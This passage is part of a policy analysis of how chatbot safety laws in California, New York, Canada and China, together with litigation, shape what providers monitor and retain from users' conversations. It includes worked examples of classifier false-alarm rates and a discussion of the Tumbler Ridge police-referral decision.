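| OpenAI's prompts about 710 random articles | Over 68,000 replies | None |
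| OpenAI's attempts to force copying of 19 articles | Over 9,400 prompts | On average, 2.3% of an article's text |
| Publishers' attempts to force copying | Over 250 million prompts, some to non-public models | Parts of under 2.6% of the articles; on average, under 4.4% of the text of each |

The 24 cases amount to about one in 830,000 conversations, and the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. The publishers fought to obtain the sample, but they now dispute that it is representative and want to bar OpenAI from relying on it. They say OpenAI replaced about 10 per cent of the chats originally selected, because of deletions and processing errors, and that the resulting sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up live web pages.

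The tests exposed no users and showed whether the models can reproduce articles. Only the chats could show how often the models did this for real people, which matters in copyright law because the harm to a publisher's market depends partly on scale. Many rules on chatbots can be enforced without that number. One false claim can breach a ban on claiming to be a doctor, but a law that punishes only a widespread pattern gives both sides a reason to demand the logs.

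### How liability changes what providers keep

OpenAI had to keep chats its users had deleted because of a lawsuit, not a chatbot statute. American companies must preserve relevant evidence once they have reason to expect a lawsuit, and courts can punish them for deleting it. The News Plaintiffs want the judge to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. A provider that already faces dozens of suits over injuries can expect more, so its lawyers may advise it to delete as little as possible.

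Records can also help a company defend itself. Suppose parents allege that a chatbot ignored their daughter's talk of suicide. If the company kept the conversation and the classifier's scores, it can show that the chatbot displayed a helpline number three times. If it erased them, the family's screenshots may be its only evidence. The company therefore has a reason to log every user's conversations, since it can't predict which one will lead to a lawsuit.

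Litigation also gives companies a reason to keep less data, because nobody can obtain a chat that no longer exists. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that companies that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with". A short retention period, adopted before any dispute arose, would have kept many users' chats from reaching the publishers. But it can also leave injured users without proof if they saved no copy.

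A provider's incentives to keep records and monitor conversations depend on which defences the law allows. If a company can avoid liability by proving that it took reasonable care, it will want to keep records that show this. If it is liable for harm however careful it was, old records are less useful in its defence, but it has a stronger reason to examine conversations as they happen and intervene. Either rule can increase monitoring even if it doesn't explicitly require it.

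This issue is behind the dispute over A5607, a New Jersey bill on chatbot liability. The campaign site Reclaim the Net objected in a headline, *New Jersey Wants "Accountable" Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, nevertheless supports the bill, arguing that strong liability is necessary because the major chatbot companies have shown "over and over again" that they won't voluntarily put users' safety before profits.

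EPIC can be right that companies need pressure even if the privacy objection is also right about how they will respond to it. A company that fears damages may remove a manipulative feature, which does not reduce users' privacy, or it may scan and store more of what they write, which is often easier than redesigning a popular product. Legislators can influence the choice by tying liability to product design and by limiting how long a company may keep chats for its own defence.

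A safety law that does not protect stored chats leaves them open to use in unrelated lawsuits. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have suicide-prevention protocols but created no privilege for the user data that platforms retain. In *California's companion-chatbot law may be creating discoverable records in family law cases*, Berenji (2026) warns that this data may be available in family courts. A father who told a companion chatbot about suicidal thoughts could have those messages used against him in a custody dispute. The word "creating" in the title overstates the argument, since platforms already kept such chats by default. The law does add to the danger if companies respond by keeping extra records, such as a log of each time their software flagged a user as suicidal. Such a log might help a company prove that it followed its protocol, but it would also give the other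 parent's lawyer a dated list of those flags.

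## What does a duty to detect danger require?

A provider can log suicide flags only if its software checks for suicidal users, and some laws now require that check. These laws require more monitoring of conversations than most bans do. A provider can obey a ban on encouraging self-harm by training and testing its model, without opening any customer's chats. But a duty to respond when a user mentions suicide requires the provider to examine every message, because it can't know in advance which users will mention it.

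That examination can be very light. A provider could train the model that writes the replies to recommend a helpline whenever someone sounds suicidal, without having another model or a person read the conversation. Most of the loss of privacy comes from what a law requires beyond that reply, such as counting these cases, storing a record, having a person review the conversation, or calling a parent or the police. Legislators in California, China and Canada have made different choices about these further requirements.

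### California: a notice and a yearly count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. To let such a chatbot engage with users, an operator must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. The Act does not require anyone to read the chat, store it, or tell a parent or the police.

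From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must describe their protocols and state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and it must not include personal information about users. An operator can get this number by counting how often the referral notice appears, without recording who saw it.

Under the bill's 28 March 2025 version, operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal ideation in users and how often the chatbot brought up the subject itself, and to undergo regular third-party audits (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). Both counts and the audits were still in the bill in July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025). By early September the California Legislature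 had replaced the two counts with the number of referrals, and the final Act does not require audits.

Counting how often a chatbot raised suicide would probably have intruded most on users' privacy, because software or a person would have to follow both sides of the exchange and decide who mentioned the subject first. If a user writes "I can't do this any more" and the chatbot asks about suicidal thoughts, either could reasonably be said to have raised it. But this was also the only count that measured the chatbot's own conduct. The number of referral notices depends on how distressed users are and how sensitive the software is. One person can trigger ten notices, and a provider that reduces false alarms will report a lower figure even if its users are just as distressed.

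The final Act also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", although they no longer have to report such a measurement. It doesn't specify which methods qualify. A cautious provider might decide to check its classifier against real conversations, which people would have to read and label.

Vague wording can also increase monitoring. The EFF opposed the March draft partly because it was unclear what would count as a sufficient protocol, an objection quoted in the Senate committee's analysis. Under the final Act, anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A provider that doesn't know how much detection is enough has a financial reason to do more than the legislature intended.

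### China: a draft duty to assess emotions

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

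California's duty applies when a user expresses something specific, but dependence develops over weeks and a single message rarely reveals it. A provider could estimate dependence from the hours someone spends in the app, without reading any messages. But to distinguish a dependent user from one who enjoys long conversations, it would probably have to examine what they write and compare it with what they wrote before. It would have to do this for every user, including the many who are not dependent. The draft told providers to protect privacy while making these assessments, but to assess dependence, a provider must still recognise returning users.

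The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft shows how far a detection duty can extend, but not what the final text requires of Chinese providers.

### Canada: an interrupted conversation

The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It was still before a parliamentary committee on 5 December, so none of its duties applies yet. The bill would cover chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, if they reach a number of users to be set by later regulations or if the government specifically designates them.

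Section 51 would apply when a user expresses suicidal ideation or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would have to "immediately interrupt its interaction" and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and lets them talk to a human. California requires only a notice, which can appear while the conversation continues.

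The Canadian wording is also strict about results. For harmful replies, the bill requires only measures "adequate to mitigate the risk", but section 51 requires measures that cause the interruption whenever a user expresses one of these things. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that the bill includes a due diligence defence, so a provider that missed a case could still argue that it had taken proper care. But the penalty could reach C$10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so many providers would prefer to interrupt too often.

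Section 12 of the bill gives little protection against the scanning that section 51 makes necessary. Under section 12, nothing in the bill requires an operator to search proactively for "harmful content". But the bill defines that term as seven categories, including content that incites violence and content that induces a child to self-harm. An adult's message saying "I want to die" fits none of these categories. A threat to kill someone could fall under both sections, and the bill doesn't explain how the two sections interact.

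The bill's duties on social media companies do not cover private messaging features, but it has no equivalent exception for conversations with a chatbot. The scheme would therefore apply when a teenager tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, but not when the teenager tells a friend in a private message. There is some reason to treat the two differently, since the chatbot is the company's own product and its reply could make matters worse.

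Operators would also have to keep all records needed to determine whether they are complying. The regulations could narrow this duty, but without limits, a provider might keep a log of every interruption and the messages that led to it. The bill sets tighter limits on outside access. Accredited researchers could request data that a provider used to prepare its public safety plan, but the inventory they choose from excludes messages between users and the chatbot.

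### From a flag to the police

Providers already do much of this voluntarily, and OpenAI's published policy shows how a user's message can reach the police. OpenAI treats danger to the user differently from danger to others. When someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT responds with empathy and points to a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain (CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* describes the response to both kinds of danger). Trusted contacts and linked parents can also receive an alert, as described earlier. California's Adam's Law, a child-safety statute that CalMatters (2026) lists as enacted on 10 September 2026, also deals with crises involving children.

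If the software detects a user who is planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to what OpenAI calls "specialized pipelines", where a small team trained on the company's usage policies reads it. The reviewers can dismiss the case as low risk, ban the account or, if the threat is imminent, refer it to the police. After a ban, OpenAI may close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

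The August 2025 announcement of this policy left basic questions open. The German news site heise online asked whether OpenAI scans all conversations, including those of paying users who had opted out of training, but had received no answer when it published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with – and has a connection to authorities*. It was also unclear whether OpenAI would alert police where the user lives or where the company is based. To alert police near the user, the company has to know or find out where the user is, so a referral can require more personal data than the conversation contains.

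In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people a week. It also estimated that 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These estimates describe what people write and don't predict how many will attempt suicide. OpenAI warned that small changes in method can shift such low figures considerably. The company could only make the estimates by examining users' conversations.

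### Which steps can leave no record?

A provider could check a message and display a helpline number without keeping a record of either, but some rules require a record. A 2026 California bill would require a pause in the conversation after two "credible crisis expressions" within 72 hours, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists. To apply this rule, the provider would have to keep a record of the first expression for up to 72 hours, even if the user starts a new chat.

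The table shows the least that each step needs. Providers often keep more.

| Step | What the provider needs | Can it avoid a lasting record? |
|---|---|---|
| Software checks a message | The text, which the server already has | Yes, if it discards the result |
| Helpline notice or interruption | A flag during the conversation | Yes, apart from the user's own saved chat |
| Yearly count of notices | A running total | Yes, the total identifies nobody |
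| Pause after two warnings in 72 hours | The account and the time of the first warning | Partly; the entry needs no words from the chat and can expire after three days |
| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | A flag and the contact's details | No, the recipient learns what happened |
| Human review | The relevant messages | No, a copy must last until someone reads it |
| Police referral | The user's identity and usually the messages | No, the police keep their own file |

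The first three steps are enough for the crisis notice and the yearly count in SB 243. They would also be enough for the interruption in Canada's section 51 if the regulations didn't require a log as proof. A record is unavoidable once another person has to act on the conversation.

Keeping no records has disadvantages too. A user can hardly appeal a ban if the provider has erased the messages that led to it. A regulator cannot check a yearly total against the conversations behind it, so a provider could invent the number. And if the software fails to flag a suicidal user, there is no record of the failure. Canada's bill partly addresses this last problem by requiring a tool for users to report that the chatbot failed to respond to a crisis. These reports reveal some missed cases without anyone searching other people's chats, although someone in a crisis may be unable to file one.

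### How many flags are wrong?

Screening for rare dangers produces many false alarms, even when the software is very good. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. Its classifier correctly labels 99 per cent of the dangerous conversations and 99 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |
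| Flagged | 990 | 99,990 | 100,980 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,899,010 | 9,899,020 |

The classifier finds nearly all the dangerous conversations, yet about 99 per cent of its flags are wrong. The general formula uses three numbers. Let *b* be the share of conversations that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous ones that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The proportion of flags that are correct is then

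*s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier flags 99 per cent of dangerous conversations and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Only 0.98 per cent of its flags would be correct. When danger is this rare, that figure depends mostly on how often the classifier flags harmless conversations. For half of the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 harmless conversations.

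A human reviewer can remove many of the errors, but has to read harmless conversations to do so. At five minutes each, the 100,980 flagged conversations would take about 8,400 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. Suppose the reviewers are also right 99 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the software's. They would pass on about 980 dangerous conversations and 1,000 harmless ones, so about half of the people they reported to the police would be harmless. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, since a violent short story without any introduction could mislead both the software and the reviewer. But a reviewer who reads the whole conversation may find the line in which the user mentions a writing class.

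False alarms are also unlikely to fall evenly on all users. A crime novelist, a nurse, a bereaved parent or a person recovering from a suicide attempt may trigger several flags for violence or suicide, while someone who asks for recipes will rarely trigger one. These people have good reasons to discuss these subjects, and some of them need privacy more than most.

Suicidal thoughts are more common than plans to kill, so a larger share of the flags for them would be correct. If 0.15 per cent of 10 million users show signs of suicidal planning, that is 15,000 people. The same classifier would flag 14,850 of them and 99,850 other users, so about 13 per cent of its flags would be correct. That may be acceptable if the only consequence is a helpline number, which a novelist flagged by mistake can ignore. It is harder to accept if the chatbot must end the conversation, and much harder if the police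 visit the user's home.

The example also shows that California's yearly count may reveal little about how many users are in danger. If each flagged user saw one notice, the provider would report 114,700 referrals, more than seven times the number of users who actually showed signs of planning. Halving the false alarm rate would reduce the reported number by about 44 per cent, with no change in how many users were in danger.

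The 99 per cent in these examples is an assumption, and there is little public evidence on actual error rates. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* repeats a claim from the Raine family's lawsuit that OpenAI's moderation technology detects self-harm content with up to 99.8 per cent accuracy. If that accuracy held for both kinds of conversation in the first example, the classifier would raise 998 correct flags and 19,998 false ones, so fewer than one in twenty would be correct.

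A single accuracy figure can also mislead. If only 1 conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, software that never flags anything is right 99.99 per cent of the time, which is better than 99.8 per cent, but it misses every dangerous conversation. To judge a detection system, a regulator needs to know the share of dangerous conversations it misses and the share of harmless ones it flags. The regulator also needs to know how the provider decided which conversations were dangerous, because for violence this may not become clear for months, or ever.

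### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI faced this uncertainty in June 2025, when its automated system flagged the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that over several days the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because its leaders saw no credible and imminent risk of serious harm.

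The software had raised a flag and people had discussed it, so more scanning would not have fixed this. The dispute is about what OpenAI should have done next. A company that reports only imminent threats is unlikely to report someone eight months before an attack. With a lower threshold, OpenAI might have reported this user to the police. The police might have known of other warning signs that OpenAI couldn't see, and a weak signal can matter when combined with others.

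But the case alone cannot show that a lower threshold would be better, because that depends on how many other users wrote similar things and harmed nobody. Suppose OpenAI had banned 1,000 accounts for comparable messages, and one of the users later killed someone. A rule to report them all would have given the police the killer's name and 999 others. Some of those other people might have needed help, and some might have been writing fiction. The harm of a mistaken report also depends on whether the police respond by quietly checking their files or by making an armed visit. OpenAI could help outsiders judge the trade-off by publishing how many accounts it bans for violent content and how many it refers to the police.

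After the shooting, federal officials met OpenAI, which later told the government it was strengthening its criteria for referrals, according to *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, by the blogger arcanistzed. The government introduced Bill C-34 in June. DLA Piper considers the bill's crisis-intervention clause "almost certainly a direct response" to Tumbler Ridge. If section 51 had been in force in 2025 and the user had expressed an intention to kill or injure someone, ChatGPT would have had to break off and offer a crisis service. But describing violent scenarios may not amount to expressing an intention, and the user could have ignored the offer.

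The bill directs a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when an operator *should* notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but it does not oblige operators to do so. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's was in 2025, because suspicion is enough and the danger doesn't have to be imminent. Both the messages from June 2025 and many harmless ones would have been more likely to meet it.

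Each provider would also have to submit a digital safety plan that describes its criteria for notifying the police, "if any". A provider with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. The plan would have to give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances of each, but the public version would have to leave out the circumstances to protect investigations. Canadians would learn how often a company reported its users, which is more than they know now, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish how many of those reports were mistaken.

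These provisions have drawn less attention than the bill's ban on social media accounts for under-16s. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) describes several days of debate in the House of Commons in October, much of it about that ban and the age checks it would require. Jacob Mantle, a Conservative MP, cited government estimates that appointing the regulator and producing rules or guidance would take 12 to 18 months or more. The police guidelines could face the same delay, since the Commission has to write them.

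Committee hearings began in November. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, cited Tumbler Ridge in his testimony and said he was open to amendments. On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would consider amendments in the new year.

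## What can rules on design achieve without transcripts?

A provider's software has to examine every conversation to detect danger. A rule about the product itself may not require this. If a law makes providers switch off a chatbot's memory for children, an investigator can open a test account registered to a child and see whether the memory is off. California and New York enacted laws for minors in September and October 2026. Both regulate design, at least in form. California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) mostly governs the steps a provider takes to make its product safe. New York's law (S9051B in the Senate, A10379C in the Assembly) mostly governs the replies the product gives, so investigators may have to get more of their evidence from conversations.

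### The two laws

Most duties in Adam's Law start on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a provider to assess the risks to children in writing before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot that children may use. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, unlawful discrimination and highly offensive intrusions on privacy. The provider must summarise its test methods and results, and explain why if it relied only on public benchmarks, which are standard tests anyone can run. It must then take and document reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found.

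The Act also sets defaults for children's accounts. Memory of earlier conversations and push notifications are off, and use is limited to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Providers must take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from doing 14 things when talking to a child, such as encouraging self-harm, claiming to be human, expressing romantic interest or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

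New York's law, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), forbids providers to offer 12 categories of "unsafe AI companion features" to minors, or to anyone whose age they have not checked. Several categories concern the chatbot's persona. It may not suggest that it is human or has emotions, imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, offer personal opinions, flatter the user, or bring up the user's feelings unprompted. Other categories cover sexually explicit material, the promotion of suicide or drug abuse, and encouragement to keep the conversations secret. The attorney general can add features to the list if they simulate companionship or deceive minors. The law has no risk assessments, audits or parental controls.

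Only the attorney general can enforce the New York law. The bill introduced in January, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would also have let injured users sue. The attorney general can seek fines and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its text and Levy's Associated Press report, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), although Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June.

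Both laws cover more than apps that people buy for companionship. New York's covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, with narrow exceptions for uses such as customer service. California's covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, a guide from the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect that definition to include some general-purpose chatbots.

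### What a California auditor examines

Adam's Law has two versions of its audit section. The second applies if AB 1405, a separate law creating a public register of AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as enacted on 9 September, and California laws normally take effect the following January, so the second version should apply.

The Act defines the audit as an assessment of a provider's "internal controls, processes, and systems". The auditor has to report whether the provider has "established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law. Specifically, the report must describe:

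- the provider's policies for meeting each requirement;
- the steps it took to reduce risks to children, and the tests it ran to see whether they worked;
- its controls over the crisis protocol, the default settings, the 14 forbidden behaviours, and the use of children's data for advertising;
- any material departures from the law, with an explanation;
- the senior staff responsible and the powers they have.

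The auditor may see "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit. The audit section never mentions conversations. An auditor could do most of the audit with test results, software settings and internal procedures.

But checking whether a provider "adhered" to its crisis protocol may require transcripts. An auditor might want to see cases in which a child needed help, and conversations are the best records of those cases. The Act doesn't list conversations among the things an auditor may demand, but it doesn't exclude them either. It lets the provider protect "individual privacy" by requiring the auditor to work on the provider's premises and by restricting notes and copies, which suggests that legislators expected auditors to come across some personal information.

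AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents that support their findings for at least ten years, so an auditor who relied on a child's chats and was allowed to copy them would create another long-lived record. It also requires the audit report to disclose material gaps in the evidence or access. If an auditor needed conversations to judge the crisis protocol and the provider refused to show any, the auditor would have to disclose the refusal in the report.

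The June draft required risk assessments to consider "empirical data from actual use", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The legislature left this requirement out of the final Act, which removed one likely reason to study real chats. That protects users' privacy, but a provider can base its assessment entirely on tests run before release and miss problems that appear only when children use the product for months.

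### Evidence for each obligation

The table applies the same question to six obligations. The first four come from California's law, and both states have some form of the last two.

| Obligation | Evidence that would prove a breach | Are users' words needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the child that it is an AI | A test account that receives no notice | No |
| Remind the child to take breaks | A long test session without a reminder; the software's timer settings | No |
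| Keep memory off by default | The default settings; a test account whose chatbot recalls an earlier chat | No |
| Limit advertising | Records of what data the advertising system receives; advertisements shown to test accounts | Rarely |
| Do not manipulate emotionally | In California, missing or inadequate safeguards; in New York, forbidden replies to a tester or a user | Not to show that the product can do it, but usually to show what it told a particular child, or how often |
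| Do not encourage self-harm | The same, and transcripts from families | As above, and usually to prove that it harmed a particular child |

The first three obligations apply whatever a child types, so one test account can reveal a fault that affects every child using the same version. Vague wording can still make a breach hard to prove. California's earlier law, SB 243, required a break reminder every three hours for users known to be minors. Adam's Law replaces this with "usage reminders" and sets no interval, although the one-hour limit on sessions makes the reminders less important.

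The advertising rule depends partly on what the child wrote. A provider may not target an advertisement using personal information from a child's chat, but it may use an interest in goods or services that the child expressed in the current session. For example, it can show a girl an advertisement for running shoes if she asks about them, but it can't use her message that she hates her body to sell her a diet plan. An investigator can type both messages into a test account and compare the advertisements it receives, without reading a real child's chat.

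Calculating the penalty can still require transcripts. California's fines are up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If the provider left memory on, it can count the affected children from its account records, but if the chatbot sometimes told children that it loved them, only the conversations show how many received such a message.

### When a design rule depends on the reply

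New York defines unsafe features as "design features" that produce certain outputs "at any point" in an interaction. A ban on designing a chatbot to flatter children is therefore written as a design mandate, but an official would judge compliance mainly by what the chatbot says, as with a behaviour rule.

This causes difficulty because a language model's output varies. The software usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A provider may train its model carefully, test it thousands of times and still release a product that occasionally gives a forbidden reply. Let *q* be the probability that a conversation contains one, and *n* the number of conversations. If the conversations are independent, the probability of at least one forbidden reply is

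1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Suppose *q* is one in a million. After a million conversations, the chance of at least one forbidden reply is about 63 per cent. After ten million it is over 99.99 per cent, and the provider should expect about ten such replies. If each counted as a violation, the maximum fine would be $250,000, even though 99.9999 per cent of conversations had no forbidden reply.

It is unclear whether the law is that strict. According to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), the Future of Privacy Forum has pointed out that a single unexpected output might make a provider liable. A provider could answer that the law bans *features*, and that a reply it trained the model to avoid is a malfunction. The text partly supports this argument, since it forbids providers to "provide" unsafe features and does not directly forbid individual sentences. But the phrase "at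 any point" favours the stricter reading, and no court has interpreted it yet.

Until one does, a cautious provider has reason to use software to check every reply before a child sees it. For some categories, the software needs only the reply, because "I am a real person" breaks the rule whatever the child wrote. For others, it also needs the child's side of the conversation. It needs the preceding message to tell whether a question about feelings was "unsolicited", and the essay to tell whether "this is a brilliant essay" is flattery. A law with no monitoring requirement could therefore lead providers to examine whole conversations, and a provider that expects to defend itself in court may keep the results.

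California's "reasonable measures" standard reduces this pressure. One bad reply is evidence that the safeguards may be weak, but the provider can answer it by showing its training methods, test results and corrections. However, a child may receive a harmful reply without the provider having broken the law. New York's stricter wording gives providers more reason to prevent rare failures, but it puts privacy at greater risk.

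### Restrictions on memory

One of New York's categories is much closer to a true design rule. It bars a chatbot from using personal matters, or information about a minor's health or well-being, obtained from the user more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. A provider can comply by never adding old conversations to the model's input, and a regulator can check this by inspecting the software and running a test account, without anyone reading children's conversations.

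The restriction can also make a chatbot less safe. Brinsa describes an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The law may prevent the chatbot from using the first conversation to warn the child. The same problem could affect OpenAI's safety summaries, the notes that help ChatGPT recognise signs of self-harm spread over several chats. New York's law appears to forbid the chatbot from using a note from last week about a minor's suicidal thoughts.

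California avoids this conflict by excluding information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its definition of memory. But the exception weakens the rule, because a provider can keep a record of a child's crises and call it a safety measure. An auditor would have to check what the record contains and whether the provider uses it for anything else.

Neither restriction requires deletion. At the New York signing, Governor Hochul said chatbots would no longer be allowed "to keep sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health" (quoted in LaCasse). The enacted text limits the use of that information in conversation but does not forbid storing it. A provider could therefore switch memory off and still have every chat on its servers, where a court or an attacker could obtain them.

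### Objections to the two laws

In LaCasse's article, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum complains that the categories in New York's law are vague. Brinsa reports an example from her organisation in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be encouragement or forbidden flattery. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring tools and coding assistants, and that its vagueness raises free-speech concerns.

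Supporters can reply that the attorney general may issue clarifying regulations. Her office also knows the bill well because it helped write the text, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting the bill. Legislators also removed one especially awkward provision, a ban on the chatbot referring to itself as "I" or "me". But they broadened the provision on flattery. The January bill prohibited putting flattery ahead of the user's safety, while the final law prohibits flattery altogether.

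California prohibits only "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". This wording is less likely to prohibit a chatbot from congratulating a child on a good mark, but an investigator has to know the context to apply it. Narrower wording can therefore require more of the conversation as evidence, although a tester can invent a conversation instead of using a real one.

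Another criticism, which applies mainly to California, is that a provider with impressive documents may still have an unsafe product. Brinsa argues that a policy against flattering children reveals little about what a chatbot told one child the night before. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the auditor to describe the tests of each safeguard. An auditor who finds a well-written policy that was never tested should report that. Providers must also give the public a way to report incidents, and the attorney general must set up a second reporting channel by 2028.

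The timing of the audits weakens this answer. For chatbots already on the market, the first audit isn't due until 1 January 2029, 18 months after most of the duties begin. Later audits are due every two years, or before a substantial change if the provider's own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. This gives the provider a reason to find no increase. The attorney general receives a summary of each audit and can demand the full report only "for cause", while the public gets a high-level summary.

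Businesses also objected to the cost. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the June draft too prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network said it would be disproportionately expensive for startups. The final Act lets a provider use one assessment for several comparable chatbots and reuse similar work done under other laws. It also exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032. This helps small firms, but a small company can make a popular and dangerous companion app. Exempt companies still have other duties under the Act, but until 2032 the state will have to rely more on complaints and its own tests to enforce them.

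In New York, the Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* went further and argued that an earlier draft would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. The final law exempts research and technical tools that cannot discuss anything else. This exemption might cover a tutor that answers only algebra questions, but it would not cover ChatGPT. But there is good reason to include general-purpose products. As the California committee points out, many speak in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats, and ChatGPT was the chatbot in Adam Raine's case.

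These rules can also restrict adults. In New York, an adult who refuses an age check gets the children's version, which offers no personal opinions and can't remember a diagnosis mentioned the day before. In California, a provider can avoid checking ages if it applies the children's protections to everyone. A 40-year-old could then face a two-hour daily limit unless the provider knew that they were an adult. Both laws let adults avoid the restrictions by establishing their age, so the seriousness of this objection depends on how much privacy they lose by doing so.

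### What parents can see

Parental controls can protect a child from a company while exposing the child to a parent. Neither law requires providers to show transcripts to parents. California's parental controls must let a parent change the default settings and, if the child is under 16, block access. The Act's definition of a parental control also mentions "transparency tools", without specifying what they should reveal. Meta's existing controls include summaries of chats, according to the California committee. A summary could reveal to parents that their son asked about being gay, even if they never see his words.

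The final Act's rules on crises protect the child's privacy more than the June draft did. The draft would have required the provider to notify a linked parent within 12 hours whenever an account showed a substantial risk of any covered harm, including psychological or financial harm. Under the final Act, a risk of harm can require the provider to notify a parent only if the provider determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. Even then, the provider may connect the child directly to a crisis line instead, or do both. If it notifies the parent, it must also tell the child.

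A provider shouldn't send the notice if it risks serious harm to the child. This exception matters for a teenager whose parent is violent, but the provider can apply it only if it knows something about the family. It would probably have to look through the conversation, and perhaps earlier ones, for signs of abuse, so protecting the teenager may require the company's staff to read more of those conversations.

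If the provider knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it has a separate duty to notify a parent where practicable, unless it has already done so. After such a death or injury, or after a notice about an imminent threat, it must also keep the records that indicate self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years, and it can't delete the child's account during that time. The June draft would have required providers to delete children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to persistent memory. The final rule preserves evidence that bereaved parents may need, but a girl who recovers from a crisis at 15 may be unable to have her messages about it erased before she is 18.

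Parents may also be able to obtain chats under California's consumer privacy law. Adam's Law does not create that right, but it preserves parents' ability to request a child's personal information as far as the privacy law allows. A parent might therefore use a data request to get chats that the parental controls do not show. The rule on imminent threats has an exception for children whose parents may harm them, but the clause on data requests has no such exception.

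### Do these features reduce harm?

Neither law has results yet, because New York's has not taken effect and most of California's duties start in July 2027. The California committee's analysis lists suicides and attacks in which chatbots allegedly played a part. Those cases explain why legislators acted, but they can't show whether a two-hour limit or turning off a chatbot's memory would have prevented any of them.

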